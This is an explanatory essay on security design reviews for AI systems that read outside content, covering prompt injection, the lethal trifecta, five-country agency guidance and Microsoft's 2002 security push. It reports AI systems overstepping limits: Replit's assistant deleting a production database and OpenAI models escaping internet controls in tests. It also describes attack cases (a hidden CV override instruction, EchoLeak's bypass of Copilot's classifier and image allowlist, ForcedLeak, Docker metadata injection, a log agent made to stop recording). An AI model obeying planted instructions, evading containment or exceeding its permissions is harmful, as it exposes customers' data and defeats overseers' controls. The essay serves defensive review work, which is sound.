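# Security architecture reviews of AI systems that read external content: what they examine and why they are skipped

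## What can go wrong when an AI system reads outside content

A security architecture review examines a system's design: the routes that data takes through it, the permissions each part holds, the points where trusted and untrusted material meet, and the people responsible for the result. AI systems that read external content pose an unusual problem for such a review, because the content can contain instructions and a language model may follow them. External content is any text, image or file that reaches the model and that someone outside the organisation can write or influence, such as a customer's email, a web page or an uploaded document. Security practitioners use the term prompt injection for getting a language model to follow instructions placed in its input by someone with no authority to give them. The injection is indirect when the instructions arrive inside content that the system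 reads, so the attacker needs no access to the system.

An organisation deploying an AI system that reads outside content can have security staff review the design before or after launch. It can also launch first and rely on monitoring and the model's defences, or build from a standard design that others have already judged safe. The merits of each option depend on what can go wrong, and the problems start with how an application assembles its prompt.

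### Instructions and content in one prompt

A large language model is a program that takes a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and computes which token is likely to come next. An application built on a model prepares that sequence. For each task, the application fetches the material it needs, joins it to the developer's standing instructions, usually with labels to show which part is which, and passes everything to the model as a single prompt. The model's answer is a continuation of the entire prompt.

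In December 2025, David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), described this weakness in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, using a recruitment tool as his example. The application instructs the model to score whether a CV meets the employer's requirements, then adds each candidate's CV as data. One candidate has hidden text in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. If the model complies, it has treated the candidate's data as an instruction. A recruiter who sees only the score and the visible page has no obvious reason to doubt either.

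The fault resembles SQL injection, a nearly thirty-year-old attack on databases. Simon Willison (2025) explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that he named prompt injection after it because both come from mixing trusted and untrusted material. Programs send commands to a database in SQL. If a program builds a command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed into a form, a visitor who types a fragment of SQL can change what the command does. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command with a blank in it and supplying the visitor's text separately, so the database engine treats that text as a value, whatever it contains.

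David C thinks comparing prompt injection to SQL injection is dangerous because it leads developers to expect a similar fix. A database engine handles commands and values differently, so a designer can enforce the separation. A language model only predicts the next token from the tokens before it, and that mechanism doesn't distinguish instructions from data. Detecting suspicious text, marking the data as data and training the model to favour the developer's instructions all try to add the distinction on top. He concludes that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way SQL injection can be.

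The labels in a prompt do have some effect. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) treats labels and written warnings to the model as useful engineering practice, but not as hard security boundaries. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, trace the weakness to how models judge where a passage came from, which depends more on how the passage sounds than on its label. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) describes an attempt to train models to distinguish instructions from data. Its format puts each instruction and each piece of data in its own typed, identified block, and models are trained to carry out only the instructions that the prompt explicitly invokes. The paper says the design "steers" the model towards this behaviour, which is weaker than the guarantee a database engine gives.

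Could enough training close the gap entirely? Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, offer a proof that it could not. Suppose an ideal observer inspects the model's internal representation of a passage and has to decide whether the passage came from a trusted or an untrusted source, the two being equally likely. The lowest error rate that the observer can reach is

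P = ½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far the two groups of representations differ. It is 0 when their distributions are identical and 1 when they never overlap. At a TV of 0.98 the observer still errs once in a hundred cases, and only a complete absence of overlap brings the error to zero. For single tokens some overlap is certain, since words like "write" and "answer" occur in instructions and in data alike and have the same initial representation in both. For the richer representations that a model forms once it has combined each token with its context, the preprint assumes overlap and does not prove it. The impossibility result is therefore only as strong as that assumption, which is plausible, and it concerns perfect prevention: it does not establish how rare successful attacks could become. It also leaves out systems in which some mechanism outside the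 model decides which actions may go ahead. A designer can add a mechanism of that kind today, without waiting for a better model.

David C proposes treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that someone with less authority tricks into using its authority on their behalf. Engineers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he argues that a language model will stay confusable. Designers should therefore reduce the chance of confusion and the damage it can do, for instance by limiting the model's privileges to those of whoever wrote the content. Where an organisation cannot tolerate the remaining risk, he suggests that a language model may be the wrong tool.

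### A support assistant and its tools

How much damage confusion can do depends on what the model is connected to. For example, a hypothetical retailer's customer-support assistant receives content through five input channels: inbound email, attachments, notes in customer records, public web pages, and requests from staff. It can take four actions: search customer records, reply to the sender of an email, send an email to any address, and issue refunds.

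The model only produces text, so it performs none of these actions itself. When its text names a tool and gives the necessary details in an agreed format, such as the order and amount for a refund, ordinary software reads the text, carries out the action with the system's own credentials and adds the result to the prompt. The model then continues from the updated prompt and may output another request. Each request is a tool call, and a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through software tools is an agent.

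*Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (Qu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares an agent acting on a request with a compiler, which translates a programmer's text in stages into operations a machine can run. A compiler should preserve the meaning of the program it receives. An agent's task is harder because it has to preserve the user's meaning while working from a prompt that also contains other people's text. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for a summary of an inbox, and the agent's context then contains both that request and an order, from an email in the inbox, to forward all files to an outsider.

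Suppose the retailer's assistant receives an email that looks like a routine complaint about a late parcel. The sender has also included text, which a human reader would not notice, instructing the assistant to look up other customers' details and send them to an address the sender controls. When the assistant opens the email to answer it, the model may well disregard these instructions. If it follows them, it makes one tool call to search the records and another to send an email. The software carries out both because they are permitted actions, meaning actions that the system's tools and credentials allow, whether or not its designers intended them. The attack requires no stolen password or bug in the code.

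David C advises designers of a system with tools to assume the worst case, in which an attacker has direct access to those tools. The retailer would never let strangers issue refunds directly, but connecting its refund tool to a model that reads their email goes some way towards that.

Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reports that the security vendor Barracuda found phishing emails designed to manipulate both the human recipient and the recipient's AI assistant. Barracuda has a commercial interest in the threat, and the emails are evidence only of attempts, which may or may not have worked.

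Developers sometimes dismiss prompt injection because they confuse it with jailbreaking, in which a user talks a model into producing something its maker forbids. Willison insists that the two are different. A jailbreak mostly embarrasses the company that made the model, so a developer can reasonably regard it as someone else's problem. Prompt injection harms the people who use the developer's application or, in the retailer's case, the customers whose details it holds.

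### The lethal trifecta, and what lies outside it

The theft in the example depends on three properties of the assistant: it has access to private data, it takes in content that an outsider controls, and it can communicate externally. Willison named this combination the lethal trifecta in June 2025. An attacker who wants data needs all three. If the assistant could not search customer records, the injected email could not make it collect other customers' details. If the assistant took in no external content, the instructions would never reach the model. If there were no exit route, meaning any way for data to leave the system, the model might gather every record in the database and still deliver none of them to the attacker.

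Designers remove exit routes more often than the other conditions for this kind of theft. Researchers have demonstrated such theft against many products, including Microsoft 365 Copilot, Slack and ChatGPT, and according to Willison the vendors usually responded by closing the route through which the data left. Some routes are easy to miss. The retailer's assistant can obviously send data out by emailing any address, but it can also do so in an ordinary reply if the sender is the attacker. Fetching a web page can also carry data out, inside the URL that the system requests.

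A system that cannot send data out can still do harm. The hidden text in David C's CV, for example, gets the wrong person an interview without any data being stolen. In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) acknowledges that the trifecta covers only data theft, and welcomes a rule from Meta that adds "changing state", meaning any action that alters something, such as issuing a refund. If the retailer stopped its assistant from sending messages or fetching pages, an injected email could still cause a refund that the retailer does not owe. If the retailer instead cut off access to customer records, the assistant could still send a fraudulent message from the company's address.

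An attacker can change a system's state without involving money. In *Une phrase cachée dans un mail suffit à manipuler une IA* (Clubic, October 2026), Adrien Merveille of the security vendor Check Point describes a company that used AI agents to read its security logs for signs of attack. Intruders wrote an instruction into a free-text field of their own web requests, and the agent that read it stopped recording their activity for a time. Merveille does not name the company, so the story is hard to check, but the mechanism is credible. The attack did not need any data to leave the company.

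External content can also do harm without any change of state. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* is the help page for an optional ChatGPT setting that limits outbound requests in order to make data theft harder. The page warns that a malicious instruction in an uploaded file could still affect ChatGPT's behaviour and cause an incorrect answer. Qu and colleagues go further and describe content that contains no instruction, so that the harm falls outside prompt injection in the strict sense. A research paper that praises itself may, for example, win a better assessment from an agent that reviews papers. They write the property that such an agent ought to have as

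J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d)

Here J is the agent's decision, q is the user's request, d is the material the agent must read, and δ is an addition to that material with no bearing on the correct answer. The decision should be the same with or without the addition. For the retailer, a paragraph of threats or flattery should not affect whether a customer receives a refund. Restricting tools does little here, because the assistant makes the same tool call whether it grants a refund for a good reason or a bad one. A limit on the refund amount would cap the loss but would not improve the assistant's judgement.

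Removing external content altogether achieves more than removing either of the other conditions, because it leaves outsiders no way to give the system instructions. It would also leave a support assistant with very little to do, and the system could still make mistakes. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production*, a report on findings by the application-security group OWASP, describes how Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database in 2025 despite explicit instructions to change nothing, with no attacker involved. According to OWASP, the permissions that made the accident possible are the same ones an attacker would have used.

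### What a security architecture review is

The injected email was dangerous only because of how the assistant was designed. Someone decided that it should read email from strangers, search every customer's record and write to any address. Each decision may have looked sensible alone, but a security architecture review considers them together.

In the *Security Architecture review process* published by the software company GitLab, a security architect identifies the system's components and asks what data and credentials each one can reach, starting with those that face the outside world and working inward. If a component can reach more data than it needs, the architect asks whether the data could move elsewhere. The architect also lists the actors involved. Each threat can be avoided by changing the architecture or reduced by adding a security control, and the review ends with a written report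 that includes a risk assessment. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* calls for at least a data flow diagram and a record of the system's trust boundaries, where data passes between parts that deserve different levels of trust. A diagram of the retailer's assistant would show data flowing from any stranger's email to the refund tool with only the model in between.

A code review is narrower and checks whether the program correctly does what its developers intended. It might establish that the refund function handles order numbers properly. It would probably also pass the email tool, since that tool is meant to send mail to any address.

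In a penetration test, people attack the running system and report what worked. An article in ACM Queue, a magazine for software practitioners, describes this as a black-box test, in which the testers see only what an ordinary user would see, and contrasts it with a white-box review, in which they also have the code and the design documents. In practice the distinction is less clear, because some clients give their penetration testers inside information. A language model also does not always produce the same output for the same input, so an injected email that fails during the test may succeed a week later.

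A model evaluation measures how a model behaves across a set of prepared cases. Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, discusses one that the AI developer Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs in July 2026. The firm tried 72 indirect injection scenarios on coding agents, and none of its 720 attempts succeeded against three of Anthropic's models running in Anthropic's own agent with automatic approval mode on. Willison wanted more independent confirmation before he believed the problem was solved. Even if the result is accurate, it applies only to those models in that product. It gives the retailer some reassurance if its assistant uses one of the same models, but doesn't help it decide whether the assistant should have unlimited power to issue refunds.

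The methods complement one another, and GitLab's architect can ask a separate application-security team for threat models and code-level reviews. It is harder to say how much the design review adds. On a page advertising its own design reviews, Synopsys claims that half of the software defects behind security problems are design flaws, which code testing and penetration testing overlook. The figure comes from the company's experience with its clients and is best read as a seller's estimate.

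The same examination is called a retroactive review when the system is already in use. Synopsys considers early correction cheaper and less disruptive, but still recommends a design review for software that a client has already built or deployed. With the retailer's assistant in use, the reviewer can inspect its actual credentials, which may differ from those in the original plan, and read the logs of how it has used them. But changing anything is harder, because staff and customers have come to depend on the assistant. A reviewer might find that it was given the power to email any address for a trial with a single courier, and that three departments now rely on that power.

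## The case for reviewing the design, before launch or afterwards

People who favour design review start from David C's conclusion at the NCSC that a language model may never reliably separate instructions from data. If so, safety has to come from controlling the content that reaches the model, the credentials its tools hold, the routes by which data can leave and who approves its actions. These are all design choices, and they are easiest to change before anyone depends on them. An organisation should therefore review the design before launch, or afterwards if the system is already in use, because the weakness remains.

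Cyber agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom support a milder form of the premise about models. Their guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), recommends filters that look for injected instructions, but claims only that input controls can "partially mitigate" many common risks.

The premise about cost has weaker support. Steve Lipner, who directed security assurance at Microsoft, says in Dark Reading's *Making Windows Secure From The Ground Up* that studies show a bug costs much less to fix in development than after release, but he doesn't name the studies. The gap may also be smaller for an AI system than for software on millions of customers' machines. The retailer from the earlier example can remove its support assistant's permission to email any address by changing one setting. After launch,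 though, that change becomes more expensive for the three departments that have built their work around the permission. The cost argument is therefore strong when many people rely on a system but fairly weak when ten staff began using it last week.

### The five-country guidance

The American agency CISA (2026) announced the joint guidance on 1 May 2026. The guidance groups the risks of agents into five categories and illustrates each with an invented scenario.

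Privilege risks come from giving an agent more access than its task requires. In the agencies' example, an organisation gives a purchasing agent broad access to finance systems, email and contracts, and checks those permissions only at first deployment. Other agents come to rely on its output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the purchasing agent's workflow, inherits the agent's access, and approves payments that look legitimate in the logs.

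Design and configuration risks come from how someone set up the system. In a scenario close to the retailer's, an agent sorts support tickets and looks up customer accounts, and the organisation adds an outside company's scheduling component without properly reviewing its access. The system relies on stored permission decisions, so an attacker who takes over the component can use account functions that should need a fresh check each time. Poor separation then lets the attacker reach the agents that handle billing and refunds.

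Behaviour risks arise when an agent does something that its permissions allow but its owner never wanted. For instance, an agent that installs security patches is asked to apply a patch and clear the firewall logs, and it does both. Structural risks arise when agents and tools are connected, because one component's mistake becomes the next component's input. Accountability risks arise when several agents together approve a wrong payment and nobody can work out which decision caused it.

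Experienced agencies arrived at these scenarios by reasoning, and their guidance includes no data on how often such failures happen. But the scenarios explain why the agencies think analysing components one at a time is not enough. In most of them, the problem comes from how the parts fit together, which is what a design review examines. The agencies recommend threat modelling (systematically working out what an attacker could do to a system) when an organisation plans a deployment, and regular third-party reviews of high-privilege architectures.

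The agencies advise organisations to start by using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, without broad or unrestricted access. They suggest first asking whether a repetitive process could be dropped altogether. An organisation should then extend an agent's access and autonomy in phases, and withdraw them if the agent fails. Until standards mature, the agencies put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains".

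Taken literally, this rules out the retailer's assistant, which reads customer records and moves money. It also conflicts with common practice. Reuters' *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (2026) reports that all major US banks deploy agents, in areas that include payments and transactions. The agencies have not relaxed their position. The Canadian edition, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), still included the restriction after a revision in September.

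An organisation that uses agents for more than low-risk tasks can still classify their actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, following the agencies' method. A bad draft reply does little harm if a person reads it before it goes out. The retailer may recover a mistaken refund with some effort, but it cannot recall a leaked customer list.

### Working through the systems already in use

A retroactive review begins with finding the systems. Brockway (2026), in *Inheriting the Receipts*, recommends an inventory of AI tools, the identities that use them, and the data sent to outside providers. He works for TrustedSec, a consultancy with an interest in selling such work, but his account of where AI tools go unnoticed is plausible. Purchasing records should show the assistants a company bought openly, but are unlikely to show browser extensions, plugins that engineers installed through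 personal accounts, AI features that a supplier switched on in existing software, or agents that a business team built itself.

The reviewer therefore needs evidence that doesn't depend on self-reporting. Useful sources include the list of outside applications with access to company mailboxes, the keys issued for AI services, and network traffic to model providers. The five-country agencies recommend keeping a registry of approved agents, comparing it periodically with the agents actually running, and denying access to any agent that isn't on it. Denying access also gives teams a reason to register their agents.

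The next task is to rank what turns up. This needs only a few facts about each system: whether it reads external content, what private data it can reach, how data could leave, and what it can change. Its owner can supply most of the answers, but the reviewer should check them against the system's credentials. Any system with all three parts of the lethal trifecta goes near the top. The reviewer also asks what harm an attacker could do without taking any data. Following David C's worst-case assumption, the ranking depends on the damage that a successful attack could do. A hypothetical ranking for the retailer might look like this:

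| System | External content | Private data | Exit route | What it can change | First response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support assistant | Emails, attachments, web pages | All customer records | Email, web requests | Refunds | Restrict at once |
| CV screener | Applicants' CVs | Applicants' details | None | Interview list | Have a recruiter check its choices; examine soon |
| Summariser of public product reviews | Reviews by anyone | None | None | Nothing | Short review |
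| Staff handbook search | None | Internal policies | None | Nothing | Short review |

The retailer should restrict the support assistant's permissions without waiting for the full review. It could immediately limit outgoing email to replies and the courier's address, confine record searches to the customer who wrote in, and have staff approve each refund. To do this, it only needs to confirm that the permissions exist and check enough of the logs to see whose work will be interrupted. If the review later finds a restriction unnecessary, the retailer can easily lift it. Because the assistant is already in use, the reviewer should also save the logs and search them for signs that someone has exploited the weakness.

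The review covers the channels through which content arrives, the actions the system may take and the people responsible for it. The reviewer needs a current data flow diagram, the system's current credentials, a sample of its past tool calls, and an interview with the people who run it. Someone other than the builders should do the review. *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (Lipner and Howard, 2005) describes a version of this at Microsoft, in which a product team filled in a questionnaire and then met a reviewer from a central security team. If that review found a pattern of flaws, Lipner and Howard thought the right response was to fix the cause as well as the flaws. At the retailer, finding three agents with unlimited email access would suggest a fault in how the company issues credentials.

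The risk owner, the named person who accepts the remaining risk and answers for it, should use the findings to decide whether to keep, change or withdraw the system. They need to know what an attacker could still do after the proposed changes, what the system is worth to the business, and how people would do the work without it. A recruiter who reads every CV anyway may gain so little from the screener that even a small risk is hard to justify. Withdrawing a system means revoking its credentials as well as removing users' access, because an attacker can still steal a working key after people stop using the agent.

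The decision holds only for the system the reviewer examined. The agencies' purchasing scenario goes wrong partly because nobody rechecks the permissions after deployment. A new input channel, a new tool, wider credentials or a change of model should therefore trigger another review. So should a change in how people use the system, such as a second department adopting it or another agent starting to act on its output. Rewording the assistant's instructions to make it more polite needn't trigger one, because the new wording doesn't change what an attacker who gained control of the assistant's tools could do.

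Triggers work poorly if they depend on someone remembering them. Brockway recommends putting prompts, system instructions and model versions under change control, the process software teams use to record and approve changes. A rule in that process can then send the relevant ones to a reviewer. The rule won't catch a feature that a supplier adds without telling anyone, so systems near the top of the ranking also need a review at fixed intervals.

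### When people depend on the system, and when a short review is enough

Before launch, whoever wants a permission has to argue for it, but once people have used it for six months, the reviewer has to argue for removing it, usually with no incident to point to. Brockway thinks pausing adoption is "not on the table", because reversing it would probably cost more than most organisations can absorb. He gives no figures, and his claim is about adoption as a whole, whereas the retailer can keep its assistant and remove only the permission that makes it dangerous.

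When a review leads to a change that disrupts people's work, the organisation needs a substitute ready before the change takes effect. The three departments that email outside addresses through the assistant could each supply a short list of the addresses they need. If the retailer has to switch the assistant off altogether, staff must be able to answer customers by hand, and the retailer should test that arrangement in advance. The reviewer should also record the old settings so that the retailer can quickly undo a change that breaks something important.

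Many systems don't need this much attention. Under the policy that Lipner and Howard describe, Microsoft began requiring its full security process for software that handled personal or sensitive information, that organisations would use, or that connected to a network. It exempted stand-alone programs, such as games for very young children, if they did not interfere with the computer's security.

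A similar rule for AI systems would depend on what a successful injection could achieve. The retailer's summariser reads reviews that anyone can write, so an attacker can reach it. But it holds no private data, has no tools, and shows its output to staff as plain text, which prevents links and images from loading automatically. The worst likely result is a misleading summary. The reviewer can confirm these facts from the configuration, approve the summariser, and record the limits that the approval depends on. The short review would no longer apply if someone connected the summariser to the ordering system so that it could drop unpopular products, because a supplier could then lose its contract over a false summary.

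### The banks that re-examined their agents

Several large and mid-sized US banks carried out reviews of this kind in 2026 in response to an incident that July, Reuters reported on 23 November. During cybersecurity tests, OpenAI models got past controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into outside systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. The banks set up internal teams to study how the models had done it, check their own systems for similar weaknesses and recommend protections.

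Most of the resulting changes were to the systems around the model. Banks separated agents from critical systems, restricted their credentials and limited how long they could keep working. They also kept passwords and activity records out of the agents' reach, so that an agent could not alter the evidence of its actions. Some of these controls already existed, and the banks tested or extended them. They reviewed "kill switches" for disconnecting a malfunctioning agent. They also tested backup processes for loan processing, fraud detection and financial-crime reviews, because a shutdown could interrupt the bank's business.

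Nearly all of this comes from unnamed sources, and some details come from a single person. Reuters gives no count of the weaknesses the teams found, and no bank had suffered such an incident, so nobody can yet tell how much the changes helped. The July incident differed from prompt injection, since nobody had planted instructions for the models to follow, but tighter credentials limit the damage regardless of why a model misbehaves.

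The banks' experience also complicates the preference for reviewing before launch, because such a review would have to rely on testing. Naresh Raheja, a risk specialist who used to work for a US banking regulator, told Reuters that agents can behave after deployment in ways that testing did not reveal.

### Microsoft's security push of 2002

The idea of stopping work to review existing software is much older than AI agents. In early 2002 Microsoft halted development of Windows to look for security weaknesses, both in products that customers already used and in a server version that was in beta testing. Lipner described the effort to CODE Magazine that September, in Stevenson's *Interview with Microsoft's Steve Lipner*. Microsoft trained 8,500 people to write secure code in the last week of January, and from 1 February everyone stopped other work to concentrate on security. By the end of March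 they had settled on a set of design changes and begun fixing the weaknesses they had found. They then returned to normal development to finish the work.

Other accounts describe a larger or longer effort. Microsoft (2003) reported that it involved more than 11,000 engineers and took ten weeks, while *A Look at Windows .NET Server Security* (Thurrott, 2002) reported a halt of 10 to 12 weeks. In July 2002, Bill Gates told customers that the effort had cost more than $100 million so far that year, according to *Microsoft Spent $100M on Trustworthy Computing* (Olavsrud, 2002).

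Teams began by using threat models to decide what to examine first, based on how exposed each part was and how badly it could go wrong. They made sample code a top priority, even though it did not run as part of Windows, because outside developers copied it into their own products. A template that teams copy to build AI agents would deserve the same priority. An individual developer also had to sign off on each Windows source file. One critic objected that the people who had written the insecure code were now writing the plans to fix it. Michael Howard, one of the trainers, replied in *RE: Microsoft developers feel Windows pain* (2002) that his group had reviewed and commented on every plan.

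Many of the resulting changes removed access instead of repairing code. Microsoft disabled more than 20 services in Windows Server 2003 or reduced their privileges. It wanted to remove some old features, but customers still relied on them, so it switched them off by default and warned that later versions would drop them. The retailer could likewise turn off its email permission for everyone and let departments ask for it back. The Windows changes inconvenienced developers. Howard warned them in *Development Impacts of Security Changes in Windows Server 2003* (2003) that services their programs relied on might no longer be running.

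In 2004 Microsoft published counts of its security bulletins, the notices it issues about vulnerabilities:

| Product | Period compared | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows 2000 Server and Windows Server 2003 | First 320 days on sale | 40 | 9 |
| SQL Server 2000 | 15 months either side of Service Pack 3 | 13 | 3 |
| Exchange 2000 | 21 months either side of Service Pack 3 | 7 | 1 |

The Windows figures cover only bulletins rated critical or important. Critics suspected that a change in the rating scale had made the comparison look too favorable, and Howard replied in Microsoft's *An Update on the Windows Server 2003 Vulnerability Count* (2004) that the company had re-rated the older bulletins under the newer rules. The SQL Server and Exchange figures come closest to testing retroactive review, because they compare a product already on sale with itself. Still, the numbers are small,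 Microsoft did the counting, and Lipner and Howard thought it too early for conclusive claims.

The improvement is also hard to credit to design review in particular, because the push included training, code review and testing as well. Microsoft did report that threat-model analysis found half of all the bugs identified during the Windows push. The company's security team later ranked threat modelling as the most valuable part of its process and considered penetration testing much less thorough. Lipner and Howard present that ranking as the team's opinion.

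The comparison with AI systems is limited because nobody can yet fix prompt injection permanently, as Microsoft's engineers could fix a coding error. Their reductions in access apply better to AI systems, because restricting a service's privileges limits the damage even from undiscovered flaws.

Lipner told Stevenson that Microsoft would do the threat modelling for the next version of Windows earlier, when it has most influence on the design, and would probably still have a push towards the end. He and Howard later explained that the late review is valuable because it examines the finished product, including old code that nobody had changed.

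## What a review examines: the channels through which outside content arrives

If a reviewer asks the retailer's developers what their support assistant reads, they will probably mention email first. That leaves out much of the text that reaches the model. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, describe one step of an agent's work with a formula that helps to complete the list:

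aₜ ~ f(· | p, Trₜ₋₁, Mₜ)

Here aₜ is the agent's action at step t, and f is the language model that produces it from the user's request p, the stored memory Mₜ, and the record Trₜ₋₁ of everything the agent has done and seen so far in the task. Anything to the right of the bar can influence the action, so all of it belongs in the inventory of input channels. A web page that the agent fetched at step two is still in the record at step nine, when the agent decides whether to send an email.

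If the system is already in use, the reviewer can take a few complete prompts from the logs and trace every passage to its source. For each channel found this way, the reviewer determines who can write to it, whether anyone checks the content, whether the system reads it without being asked, and how long the content stays.

### Who writes, who checks and what stays

Siu and colleagues also draw a graph of sources, with an arrow from one source to another wherever the first may access or influence the second. A reviewer who follows the arrows back from the agent finds people whom a list of systems would omit, such as the supplier who uploads product manuals to a shared folder that looks internal. *AI Prompt Injection*, a guide from the data-protection vendor Cohesity, recommends treating write access to anything an AI system reads as equivalent to write access to the system itself.

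The person who plants instructions may already have some access to the system. Cohesity cites a 2024 case in which instructions in a public Slack channel could make Slack's AI feature reveal content from private channels. The reviewer should therefore record the least trusted person who can write to each input channel and compare that person's access with the agent's.

Checks on content are often weaker than they sound. An email filter that looks for malware may miss an attack written in ordinary English. A person who glances at a document won't see white text on a white background. Cohesity suggests scanning files for hidden text before they enter a searchable collection, which is worth doing, but a scan can miss things. Keeping anyone outside the company from writing to a channel is much better protection than filtering what arrives through it.

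Automatic reading lets an attacker choose when the assistant sees malicious content. An assistant that opens every incoming email will read one containing injected instructions within minutes. If it opens only the files a staff member selects, the attacker has to get a person to select the malicious file. Retrieval falls in between, because an employee asks a question but software searches a collection and chooses which passages to add to the prompt.

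An attacker's successful message can keep working for as long as the system stores it. Text in a chat may disappear when the chat ends, while a document in a searchable collection can turn up in answers for years. Deleting the original file doesn't necessarily delete the copy in the collection.

Some channels are easy to overlook. Calendar invitations deserve the same suspicion as email, since an outsider can often send one to any address and write anything in the description. An assistant that prepares someone's schedule may read the invitation before they accept the meeting. Web pages can change between visits, so a page that was harmless during the review may become harmful later. Uploaded files can contain comments and speaker notes as well as visible text. Support tickets often come straight from a public form.

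Outside content can also arrive in code comments. Cohesity describes a flaw in GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, in which a comment in a public code repository could lead the assistant to change a settings file so that it no longer asked for approval. Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code* (2026), which covers research by the vendor Noma Security, describes a similar case involving Docker, a system for packaging software. An attacker put instructions in a package's metadata, the information describing the package. When Docker's AI assistant inspected the package, it followed the instructions and ran the attacker's commands on the developer's machine. A reviewer who lists "packages" in the inventory but considers only the code inside them would miss this channel.

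### When an internal source becomes external

Customer databases, wikis and ticket systems contain a lot of text that outsiders wrote, but developers tend to trust them because they sit inside the organisation, behind its login page. Help Net Security describes a case called ForcedLeak, which affected Salesforce's Agentforce, an agent that works on customer records. Companies that use Salesforce can put a form for potential customers on their website, and whatever a visitor types is saved as a record in the company's database. A malicious visitor could put instructions in the form. When an employee later asked the agent to process the record, the agent treated the text as authoritative, looked up sensitive records and sent them out in the address of an image.

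The agent read the instructions from the company's own database, but a stranger had put them there through the web form. In the terms of Siu and colleagues, a single input can have several sources, which here included both the database and the stranger. The login page restricted who could read the database, but anyone could write to it through the form.

The retailer has the same problem with notes in customer records. A staff member pastes a customer's complaint into the notes so that a colleague won't have to search for it. When the assistant opens the record six weeks later, the complaint looks like a note written by staff. Having the assistant summarise the complaint instead would not solve the problem, because a summary can include an instruction from the original.

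A reviewer should therefore classify text by who first wrote it and keep that classification through every copy. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* recommends provenance labels, which record where each piece of retrieved text came from. These labels are most useful to the software around the model, which can use them to exclude a passage from retrieval. The model itself may ignore them.

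This rule works better when applied to individual fields than to whole databases. Nearly every business system contains something a customer once typed, so almost every database would count as external. An instruction can fit in a free-text field but not in one that accepts only a date or an order number. The retailer could let its assistant search order numbers and dates freely, and retrieve notes only when answering the customer they concern.

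### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their organisation's documents and messages. Aim Labs, the research arm of the vendor Aim Security, found that an outsider could extract private data from it by sending an email, and named the vulnerability EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) explains how the data moved.

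Copilot reads content from outside the company, although it looks like an internal system because only employees can use it. To answer a question, it searches the employee's mailbox, stored files, internal websites and Teams chats, and adds relevant passages to the prompt. Anyone who has the employee's address can send email to that mailbox. If an outsider's email seemed relevant to the question, it could end up in the same prompt as confidential files, and the sender could make that more likely by choosing the email's topic. Aim Labs called the flaw "zero-click" because the employee didn't have to open the email or click on anything, although they did have to ask Copilot a question.

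Microsoft used a classifier to screen content for injected instructions, but it missed an email worded as an ordinary request to its human recipient. Copilot also removed outside links from its answers, but it recognised only some of the ways to write a link. Finally, the Copilot page could load images only from approved addresses. One of these belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch content from an outside address on request.

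That let private information leave through the address of an image in Copilot's answer. The employee's browser would try to load the image automatically, and the Teams service would pass the request, including the private information, to the attacker's server. The email could also get Copilot not to cite it as a source, so the employee would see nothing more suspicious than a broken image.

Aim Labs contacted Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft finished the patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. The flaw became public in June. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that Microsoft said nobody had exploited it and customers didn't need to do anything. Microsoft scored its severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US government's National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional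 Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes some of Microsoft's changes, based on public reports. Copilot now strips embedded images and the kind of link involved from incoming outside content, which closes one path. Microsoft also reportedly added options to stop Copilot from using external communications in certain contexts, which changes what content can appear together in a prompt.

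That second kind of change addresses the weakness in the design. Microsoft's original protections inspected text or restricted where data could be sent, but none kept outsiders' emails separate from private files. Reddy and Gujral argue that EchoLeak would have failed if Copilot had never used emails from unknown outside senders to answer questions about internal projects. They propose that assistants search internal sources by default and include outside ones only when the user asks.

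The separation gets in the way of some legitimate requests. An employee who asks whether a client has accepted the latest terms needs the client's email and the internal contract in one prompt. A narrower rule could admit that client's messages and exclude everyone else's, but the client could still inject instructions. In Reddy and Gujral's comparison of defences, which is based on reasoning and not an experiment, separation keeps outside text from reaching inside data but doesn't close the automatic exit, so a reviewer would want the separation and a way to close that exit.

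Ravia instead thinks the warning sign is an outside email that refers to data beyond itself, and he wants guardrails that detect this as the system runs. Aim developed such guardrails, so it stood to gain from the recommendation. The two approaches are compatible, but separation has the advantage of working on attacks nobody recognises. Ravia also says that, as far as Aim Labs knew, no administrator's setting could have prevented EchoLeak. A customer reviewing Copilot in early 2025 could have noticed that strangers' emails and private files shared a prompt, but would have had to either raise this with Microsoft or limit what Copilot could reach.

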